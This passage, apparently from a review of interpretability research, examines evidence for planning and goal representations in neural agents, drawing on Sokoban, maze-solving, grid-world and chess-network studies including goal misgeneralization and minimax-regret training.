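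The estimated search depth depends on the scoring formula. Suppose a player has learned the knight sacrifice as a pattern and plays it without calculating. A model whose formula only counts pieces would have to search three half-moves deep, as far as the rook mate, to explain the move, so the player's estimated depth would be three half-moves. A model with a rich formula could make the opposite mistake and explain a calculated move as a recognized pattern. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trained networks on a very large set of four-in-a-row moves to estimate how well any model could predict them. Comparing a model's predictions with this estimate can show that the model leaves something out, but even a model that predicts perfectly may describe a search that the players never performed.

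### Search budgets in chess

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the amount of computation behind a move in a more general way. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they trace errors to limited search. They suppose that the player has a budget b, runs a search for b steps and then chooses. The observer doesn't know b, so the model averages over the possibilities:

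P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) · π(a | s, b)

Here π(a | s, b) is the probability that a search of b steps leads to action a in state s, and P(b) is the probability of a budget of b steps for a given player or group of players. Fitting the model means finding the P(b) that best predicts the observed moves. This is practical if the search can give an answer whenever it is stopped, because one long run also gives the answers for all smaller budgets.

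The method was first tested on simulated maze agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of new moves, compared with 20 percent for a softmax model. The test conditions were ideal because the agents used exactly the search that the method assumed.

For human chess, they assumed that players choose moves using Monte Carlo tree search. They trained a network on about 6 million moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions, then grouped players by rating and fitted budgets on about 75,000 moves.

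| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human moves, without search | 42.06% |
| Search with the same budget for everyone | 43.64% |
| Search with a fitted balance between exploring and exploiting | 43.77% |
| Search with fitted budgets | 44.17% |

The fitted budgets add only 0.4 percentage points, and even search without them adds less than two points to imitation. These small gains are weak evidence that the players searched in anything like this way. The budgets themselves are stronger evidence, because they rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available for the game, as they should if they measure how much people calculate.

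The model assumes that every player wants to win, evaluates positions in the same way, and uses tree search, so it cannot identify a player that uses some other method. If we fitted it to a policy network that had learned to imitate a long search, we would probably get a large search budget, even though the network does no search.

### Three marks of planning in Sokoban

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) ask whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should itself be said to plan. They judge planning by behavior and propose that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think.

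The main test was Sokoban, a game in which the agent walks around a small grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network, which keeps some activations from one step to the next. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, and its three layers run three times before each move. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning and had no built-in planner.

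The agent performed very well on levels it had not seen in training. The table shows the share of these levels that each kind of network solved after a billion training steps.

| Network | Built-in structure for planning | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' recurrent network | No | 99% |
| Deep network without memory (ResNet) | No | 96% |
| Simple convolutional network | No | 92% |
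| Network that simulates possible futures (I2A) | Yes | 84% |
| Tree-structured network (ATreeC) | Yes | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Yes | 56% |

The network did nearly as well with seven boxes as with four; its performance fell by 3.5 percent. When the researchers cut the number of training levels from 900,000 to 10,000, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. For a smaller version of the same network, the gap was 33.5 points.

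To test whether extra thinking time helps, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid did not improve.

Coping with new levels and learning from little data are weak evidence of planning. All the convolutional networks in the table apply the same local rule at every square, so what they learn in one part of the board carries over to the others, which would also help a network that only recognizes patterns. The benefit from waiting is stronger evidence, because the board stays the same and only the amount of computation changes. Still, the network might need the extra steps just to pass information across the board, which isn't planning.

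### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside a network of this kind. They trained probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". Here is an example of what the box probe might output, with # for a wall and × for the target. The box starts on the upper of the two down arrows.

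```
#  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  .  .  #
#  .  ↓  .  .  #
#  .  ↓  .  .  #
#  .  →  →  ×  #
#  #  #  #  #  #
```

In real levels, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some cases, a short, blocked route formed first and a longer one then replaced it. They cite these replacements as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they rely on selected examples rather than a measurement.

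They then changed the plan in levels they had built with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. At each square of the short route, they added the activations that the probe associated with "never", and at the start of the long route they added those for the appropriate direction. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added activations from untrained probes.

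| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probe decoded a new plan after the intervention, with arrows on squares of the long route that the researchers had not edited. This suggests that the added activations did more than push the agent out of one corridor and into another.

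Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used ordinary hard levels instead of specially built ones. Their box probe predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations it read redirected the box in only 49.3 percent of cases, partly because the network often avoided pushes that would have left a box stuck. The figure was 82.5 percent when they tried all three other directions and counted any success. This count is lenient, but the avoided pushes suggest that the network takes consequences into account.

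### Pacing back and forth

At the start of some levels, the agent circles back to its starting position without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues thought it was gaining time to finish its plan. The circling looks like a mistake because the agent loses 0.1 points per step, and an observer using the softmax rule would attribute it to noise. The researchers tested their explanation in several ways.

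They found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of them beginning in the first five steps. The plan was unusually poor when a cycle began. The probe's predictions scored 51 percent on a standard accuracy measure (F1), compared with 68 percent at the same point in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise. This faster improvement is weak evidence by itself, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

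The interventions are more convincing. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75 percent of the early cycles. The researchers also made the agent stand still for six steps just before it began a cycle. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. They also retrained the network with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent waited instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent waiting and circling stayed roughly constant.

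Waiting helps because the agent is otherwise too greedy. Taufeeque and colleagues found that, in levels it solved only after waiting six extra steps, the agent without the wait pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of comparing several complete plans by their value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in the same network that comes closer to this. The researchers no longer needed probes, because they found sets of activations, which they call path channels, that directly represent a direction of movement at each square. Repeatedly erasing the memory in these 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent,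 compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

In the small level above, the box could equally well go right twice and then down twice. The network would handle the choice roughly as follows:

1. The board activates a few squares next to the box and the target.
2. Connections between neighboring squares extend both routes, one square at a time, from both ends.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activation, which travels back along the route and erases it.
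4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the more active one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes. When they cut the connections between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of connections in four other networks they trained separately.

The network's path channels don't represent length. It usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make the agent choose the longer one. Since the agent loses points with every step, an observer who saw it usually take the shorter route would naturally but mistakenly infer that it compares the routes' lengths and dislikes long ones.

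### Why waiting was the best clue

The Sokoban agents are the clearest case in which behavioral and internal evidence agree. Guez and colleagues inferred from the effect of waiting that the network refines a plan step by step. If so, this refinement should be detectable inside the network, and Bush and colleagues found it there. When they made their agent wait for five steps, the plan they decoded matched its later moves better and better.

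The two kinds of evidence also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately their probes could read a plan from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given time to wait. A network that needed time only to pass information across the board might not show this correlation, and changing its decoded plan might not change its route.

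No other behavioral criterion led to such a specific prediction. Many mechanisms could explain success on new levels and learning from little data. Researchers who fit a search depth or budget to an agent's moves have already assumed that the agent searches.

However, waiting is informative only for agents that carry information from one step to the next. The ResNet in Guez and colleagues' comparison starts afresh from each board, so showing it the same board again can't improve its answer. Yet Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet can also plan in Sokoban. Likewise, a chess policy network that sees only the current position would gain nothing from waiting, even if it looked ahead on every move.

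## Do maze agents pursue the goals they represent?

A maze agent can track the cheese's location and still walk past it, whereas in Sokoban the plan inside the network usually matches what the agent then does.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents. The cheese was always in the upper right corner in the first agent's training mazes, anywhere in the upper right 2 by 2 squares in the second's, and so on up to 15 by 15 for the last. The first two agents didn't pursue cheese outside the upper right 5 by 5 squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the fifth agent, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in that 5 by 5 region.

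### Cheese or corner?

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In this small example, A is the agent, C is the cheese and T is the upper right corner.

```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  .  .  T  #
#  .  #  #  #  #  #
#  D  .  .  C  .  #
#  .  #  #  #  #  #
#  A  .  .  .  .  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The agent has to pass through square D to reach either the corner or the cheese. From D, up leads to the corner and right leads to the cheese, so Mini and colleagues call D the decision square. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then kept the 5,239 runs where the maze had a decision square and the cheese was outside the training region.

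The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of cases, so predictions based only on the claim that it "wants the corner" would usually have been wrong.

To find out what the choice depended on, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They used three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner (about 2.2 squares in the example)
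- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese (3)
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese (also 3)

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. On mazes held back for testing, the model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time, so using the three distances eliminated nearly 40 percent of the errors.

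Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. The regression shows that the choice isn't random, but a single utility function could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the cheese is worth 10 to the agent and the corner 6, and that each loses a tenth of its remaining value for every step needed to reach it. In the example, the cheese is 3 steps from D and worth 7.3, while the corner is 6 steps away and worth 3.2, so the agent turns right. If the cheese were 15 steps away, it would be worth 2.1 and the agent would go up.

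Straight-line distance could help decide between these descriptions. If an agent weighs rewards against steps and the cheese is twenty steps away, the cheese being just behind a wall shouldn't affect its choice. Mini and colleagues found that the cheese's straight-line closeness to the decision square made this agent more likely to go for it, even after accounting for the number of steps. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal.

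The evidence that straight-line distance has its own effect is weak. It is closely correlated with the number of steps (0.89), and leaving it out lowers the accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 13 of the agents, straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one. The number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner had the expected effect in all 13.

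The agent's training gives a reason to expect a mixture of goals. Going to the corner wasn't enough to earn the reward, because the cheese could be several squares away. An agent that heads up and to the right until it is near some cheese, and then goes to the cheese, would do very well in those mazes. This describes the actual agent only approximately. The researchers' online account, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, includes a maze where the agent comes within three squares of the cheese and goes to the corner anyway. In other mazes, it reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

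### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 in which the high activations moved when the cheese did.

They then used activation patching to test whether the agent relies on these channels. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change the agent's behavior as long as the cheese is in the same place in both. If the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, the agent should behave as though its own cheese had moved there.

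Across 200 mazes, replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square 40 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The difference is good evidence that the network uses the cheese's location. The changes that occurred even when the location was the same suggest that the channels also carry other information.

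Not all of the other 60 percent of cases are failures. The new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, in which case the agent shouldn't change its choice. The agent also ignores some real cheese, so it should ignore some imaginary cheese too.

A second measurement gave a weaker result. In 30 mazes, the researchers replaced the activations and averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square.

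| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels show a larger change when the cheese is elsewhere, as they should, but the difference is small. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that it is smaller than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location. Averaging over all squares is also a poor measure here, because in most corridors the agent would go the same way wherever the cheese was.

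### Moving the cheese by hand

In one experiment, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768. They chose a square in the maze, found the matching position in one of the 11 channels, and set the activation there to 5.5. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this more carefully, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and calculated

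P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the direct route to the target, and p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the agent takes each of those steps. P is therefore a typical probability per step, not the chance of reaching the target. If P is 0.7 on a ten-step route, the agent has a 3 percent chance of following it without deviating.

In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited the one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so they infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they didn't find.

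This is probably right, since the other channels would still have reflected a maze with no cheese. But the edits were also crude. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations, whereas the researchers set one number per channel, at a strength they chose by trial and error. Some of the shortfall may come from unnatural signals in the correct channels rather than from missed channels.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that looking for a goal inside a network assumes there is one particular thing to find. This network has no single such thing, since the cheese's location appears in at least 11 places. The researchers could still redirect the agent, so a goal can be studied by experiment even when it is spread across a network. The objection is stronger against applying these results to another network, which might store the location quite differently.

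### Passing by cheese it has registered

Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels "internal goal representations". Strictly, the channels show where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than to a desire, since a mouse that wanted to avoid cheese would need the same information. The channels are connected to a goal because when researchers edit them, the agent tends to go toward the place they now indicate.

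Even with the activation set to 5.5, the agent sometimes ignored the target, and it was less likely to go to targets far from its usual route to the corner. When it ignored the target, the signal for cheese was still present in the channel. So the network can represent the cheese without pursuing it, and whether it pursues the cheese depends on where the cheese is.

Another of the team's experiments also suggests that what they had found was mostly a belief. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector as the agent moved through the maze, the agent was much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved exactly as if they had removed the cheese from the maze. Adding the vector had no effect. The vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares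 of the same position. If the vector had represented how much the agent wanted cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the open path reached farther into the upper right. Adding it drew the agent toward the corner, often in other mazes too, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

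The agent may also pass the cheese because one part of its network represents the cheese's location while another part misrepresents how to get there. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a different channel in a maze-solving network, number 121, whose total activation is high when the way to the cheese is up. In mazes like those used in training, a total above 30 almost certainly means the cheese is up. The same total is much less reliable when the cheese is somewhere it wasn't in training. If later layers depend on this channel, the agent may sometimes go up because it has misjudged the direction of the cheese rather than because it prefers the corner.

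### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish mistaken beliefs from missing aims in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. At every step, the model received a text map of the whole grid, with one symbol per square, and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Its moves were optimal 97.3 percent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 percent of the time on 15-by-15 grids.

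They first tested for symmetry by reflecting the grids, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows with columns, and swapping the start with the goal. In 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how often the model reached the goal or how many good moves it made. This is reassuring, but comparing the moves themselves would be a stronger test. A model that always preferred the left-hand route around an obstacle would score equally well on a grid and its reflection, even though its route through one wouldn't mirror its route through the other.

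When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3 percent of attempts, but it is hard to say how much of this the key explains without knowing how often the model chose the same route when there was no key. The model reached the goal slightly less often with the key there (71.4 percent compared with 75.5), but with 100 pairs of attempts this could easily be chance.

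If the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as Arghal and colleagues suspect, the key is something like a second goal. But the instructions explained how keys open doors even when the grid had no door, so the model might have picked up the key because it wrongly believed it would need the key later. We can't tell which explanation is right from the model's moves alone.

### Reading the model's map

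Suppose a maze agent moves left when the goal is to its right. If it represents the goal as being on the left, the move is sensible given that representation. If it represents the goal's location correctly but moves left to get a key, it is pursuing something else. It may also represent the whole maze correctly and aim for the goal, but lack the ability to find the route.

To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on its activations from just before it began reasoning about its move. The probe received these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square contained the model, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every square gave a map of the maze.

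The maps labeled around 70 percent of squares correctly, and at best 75.7 percent. They showed walls poorly and often marked several neighboring squares as the goal, but the most likely goal square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. A simpler, linear probe reached only 39.1 percent, compared with 75.7 percent for the best probe, so either the model stores the map in a complicated form or the more powerful probe computed part of the map itself.

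The researchers then judged each move by the map instead of the real grid. On average, 57.9 percent of the bad moves were among the best moves on the map, though some would look sensible on almost any map.

There is another reason to doubt that figure. Of the model's moves, 86.9 percent were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent were optimal on the map. If the maps were the model's beliefs and it acted on them, they should predict its moves better than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues also report how often a move that was bad on the map was good on the real grid, and we can use their figures to estimate the number of moves of each kind.

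| Out of every 100 moves | 7 by 7 grids | 15 by 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Bad on the real grid, good on the map | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| Good on the real grid, bad on the map | 8.6 | 13.1 |

On the small grids, for every bad move that looked good on the map, six or seven good moves looked bad. The model evidently had information about those grids that the probe missed. On the large grids, the two counts were nearly equal, so false beliefs may account for some of the bad moves that looked good on the map, but probe errors probably account for others.

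Arghal and colleagues think the problem comes from reducing a blurred map to one position each for the goal and the model. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. This is weak support for their explanation, because allowing more positions makes more moves optimal for at least one of them.

The comparison would be most useful in the grids with keys, where it could show whether the model represented the goal's location correctly when it turned toward the key. The researchers trained the probe only on ordinary grids, with no label for a key.

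They also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterward. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing among four directions would do so in 0.1 percent of cases, but guessing between only the two directions that lead toward the goal is a stronger baseline, at about 3 percent. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75 to 60 percent after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model replaces a general picture of the grid with information about its next move.

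### Did the model use the map?

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tried activation patching. They made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the model or the goal. They kept the pairs where the model chose well in both grids and no move was optimal in both. They then replaced activations from one grid with those from the other.

Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts across three layers, while patching every layer at once always did. In a control where both grids required the same move, the model made that move in all 144 attempts, so the patching itself wasn't disrupting the model.

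The success with all layers is weaker evidence than it seems. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid text is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and we already knew it responds to the grid. Replacing them just before the answer may simply carry over a move the model has already chosen. According to the paper's main text, patching worked only in these two places, but the maps come from the point just before the model starts to reason.

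The failures with single layers are also hard to interpret because two explanations fit the results. The model may keep copies of the map in many layers, so that changing one leaves the others intact. Or it may compute its move from the text of the grid in some other way, with the map as a by-product. Arghal and colleagues favor the first explanation but describe the causal question as open.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) notes that earlier researchers struggled to intervene on the representations that linear probes had found. It therefore uses sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The aim is for each feature to have one clear meaning.

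By this standard, the evidence from the cheese-seeking agent is better. Researchers could identify the channels, predict what changing them would do, and send the agent to a new location by changing one number.

### Changing the goal by changing the mazes

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, an agent can learn to seek either the cheese or the corner and earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that ambiguous training of this kind may lead to goal misgeneralization. The obvious remedy is to include mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many such mazes are needed and how to choose them.

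Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the cheese averages 1, and one that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, and if it stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce the agent that seeks the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal whenever the share of mazes that separate the two goals is no larger than the amount by which training may fall short of the best average.

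Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets there:

Regret(π, maze) = max_π′ V(π′, maze) − V(π, maze)

V is the expected reward, π is the agent's policy and π′ is any policy it could have followed. Minimax-regret training aims to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In practice, an adversary keeps choosing mazes where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The agent that seeks the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a regret of 1 when it is elsewhere. The adversary will therefore choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to it, even if the corner has not been identified as the problem.

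A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum provably earns within 0.01 of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available mazes. This rules out the corner-seeker if the agent will later face mostly separating mazes.

A maze where walls cut off the cheese has no regret, because no policy could have done better. Choosing the mazes where the agent earns the least reward favors these unsolvable mazes, even though the agent can learn nothing in them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable mazes usually made up around 80 percent of the adversary's collection, and the agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

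In the main experiment, the cheese was usually in the upper left corner. With ordinary training, agents learned to seek the corner until the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere reached about 10 percent. All the regret-based methods taught agents to seek the cheese when that share was 1 percent. The best method, which also made small changes to useful mazes and calculated the best possible reward in each maze exactly, worked at every share tested, down to 0.001 percent. When it could also move the cheese, it worked even if every starting maze had the cheese in the corner.

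The researchers also checked that the agents with low scores had learned the wrong goal and were not just lost. Those agents did well in ordinary mazes, and they still reached the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

Training for longer helped less than training on better mazes. In a variant where the agent had to choose between cheese and a dish, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training prevented fewer errors than most regret-based methods did in 200 million steps.

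The method depends on estimating regret well. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, the best possible score is hard to find, so a practical version uses the best score the agent has achieved so far. This estimate was so misleading that one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the designers can generate separating mazes and that the reward in them is correct.

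Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Better methods and more varied training increased the number of positions where the agents succeeded, but even some successfully trained agents failed at isolated positions. An observer who had tested only a few positions could easily have missed these failures and concluded that the agent always goes for the cheese.

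### Shapes, colors and earlier training

The agent's input, as well as the mixture of mazes, influences which goal it learns. In the variant with the dish, the agent received the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. This made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish than when each position appeared once.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined such influences in 108 agents. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross, and 96 of them then trained on a second object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents had never had to choose between two objects during training.

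Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the agent chose between two objects by the softmax rule. After fitting the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would usually choose in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than color, and the agent favored crosses most.

After training on a second object, agents were still drawn to features of the first, even when those features no longer earned any reward. If the two objects shared a feature, agents learned to value it more and were slower to value the second object's new features. Agents trained on the same two objects in the opposite order could therefore end up with quite different preferences.

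## Does a chess network play the move it has worked out?

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero shows signs of working out several moves before it chooses one. In thousands of puzzles, some of its middle layers favor the winning move, but the network plays a different one.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

To find positions where looking ahead should matter, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and compared two Leela networks. The strong one has 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the weak one has 390,000. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

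1. The weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 percent.
2. The strong network gave each of those moves at least 50 percent.
3. The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so the reply was easy to predict.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a separate move. In the knight position, the first move is knight to g6, the second is the pawn's capture, and the third is rook to h4.

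Activation patching also required an edited board for each puzzle. The researchers tried a few hundred small edits per puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept an edit if it cut the strong network's probability for the solution to below 10 percent but hardly lowered the weak network's. Of these edits, they used the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

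### Three signs of look-ahead

The first sign comes from patching one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues measured how much this lowered the log odds of the solution, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 13. Patching the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 37. This comparison leaves out the edited square and the first move's square, which naturally have large effects. So what the network stores on h4, an empty square, strongly affects whether it plays its knight to g6.

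The second sign is a single link in an attention head, a part of the network that copies information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links, one for every ordered pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, the link from the third move's square to the first move's square was often unusually strong. In the knight position, this link would carry information from h4 to g6. Setting the link to zero lowered the solution's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect.

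Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 29 rook heads, whose links mostly join squares on the same rank or file. When the third move was a rook move, they cut the links leading out of its landing square in the rook heads, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In lines longer than three moves, this lowered the solution's log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Cutting links in the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads apparently help to work out what the piece would do after reaching its landing square.

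The third sign is a probe that predicts where the third move will land, given where the first one does. If the first move lands on g6, the probe scores every square y by

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6)

h_y is the activations on square y, and U and V are tables of numbers that the probe learns. The actual formula also adds a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. It was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, while the same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random parameters.

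### What the filtering builds in

The 92 percent applies to positions where the network was already known to play the whole line. Jenner and colleagues needed this condition because they couldn't check a predicted line without knowing which line to expect. But it means their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They kept only 2.5 percent of the puzzles they started with and describe their findings as an existence proof.

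The filter also favors sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original ones, usually because the opponent captures a piece the solver has just offered. In the other 17 percent of the selected puzzles, the effects were generally weaker, and the link in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other links combined.

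The strong network could still be relying on pattern recognition. The weak network's failure rules out only patterns that a network with 390,000 parameters had learned, and the strong network is about 280 times as large, so it could have learned others. If it had learned to give up the knight whenever a rook could reach an unguarded h4, it would also need information about h4, and patching that square would also change its move.

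However, the same link matters in thousands of puzzles with different pieces on different squares, which would be unlikely if the network had a separate pattern for each kind of mate. The network seems to have a general way of connecting a later move to the present one, which is most of what look-ahead requires.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square had a clear effect in most kinds of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, so the limit of the look-ahead seems to be about seven moves.

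The head in layer 12 also carries information back from later moves. It responds most strongly when two consecutive moves land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, whether these are moves one to three or three to five. It plays a larger role in puzzles that end in checkmate, while in other puzzles a different head in the same layer carries back more of this information.

Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether the network considers more than one line. To test this, Cruz searched over four million puzzles and found 609 in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other.

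This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them in a separate step, because when two moves share most of the probability, anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or only matches sophisticated patterns.

Cruz observed that in a hand-made position with two ways to mate in two, the network chose neither. The head in layer 12 still linked mainly the squares of the two mating lines, although weakly. Jenner and colleagues could not have found such cases, because they discarded every puzzle the network failed to solve.

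### The move each layer would choose

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for these failures systematically in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised). They used the logit lens, a technique from research on language models. Normally, activations pass through all 15 layers before a final part of the network turns them into move probabilities. The logit lens skips the later layers and applies that final part to the activations of an earlier one. Leela rescales its activations after every layer, so the researchers kept the rescalings from the later layers and zeroed out everything else those layers add.

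This gives a complete set of move probabilities for every layer. When Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play one another, ratings rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

One of their examples is close to the knight position with the colors reversed. Black gives up a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6.

| After layer | Favorite move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
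|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Queen takes d2 | 26% | 8% |
| 6 | Knight to g3 | 27% | 27% |
| 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49% | 19% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
| 13 | Knight to g3 | 49% | 49% |
| Final output | Knight to g3 | 88% | 88% |

The network solves this puzzle, but the winning move rises to first place and drops out of it several times before the final output. The moves ranked first after layers 3, 9 and 12 all lose.

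### Forgotten puzzles

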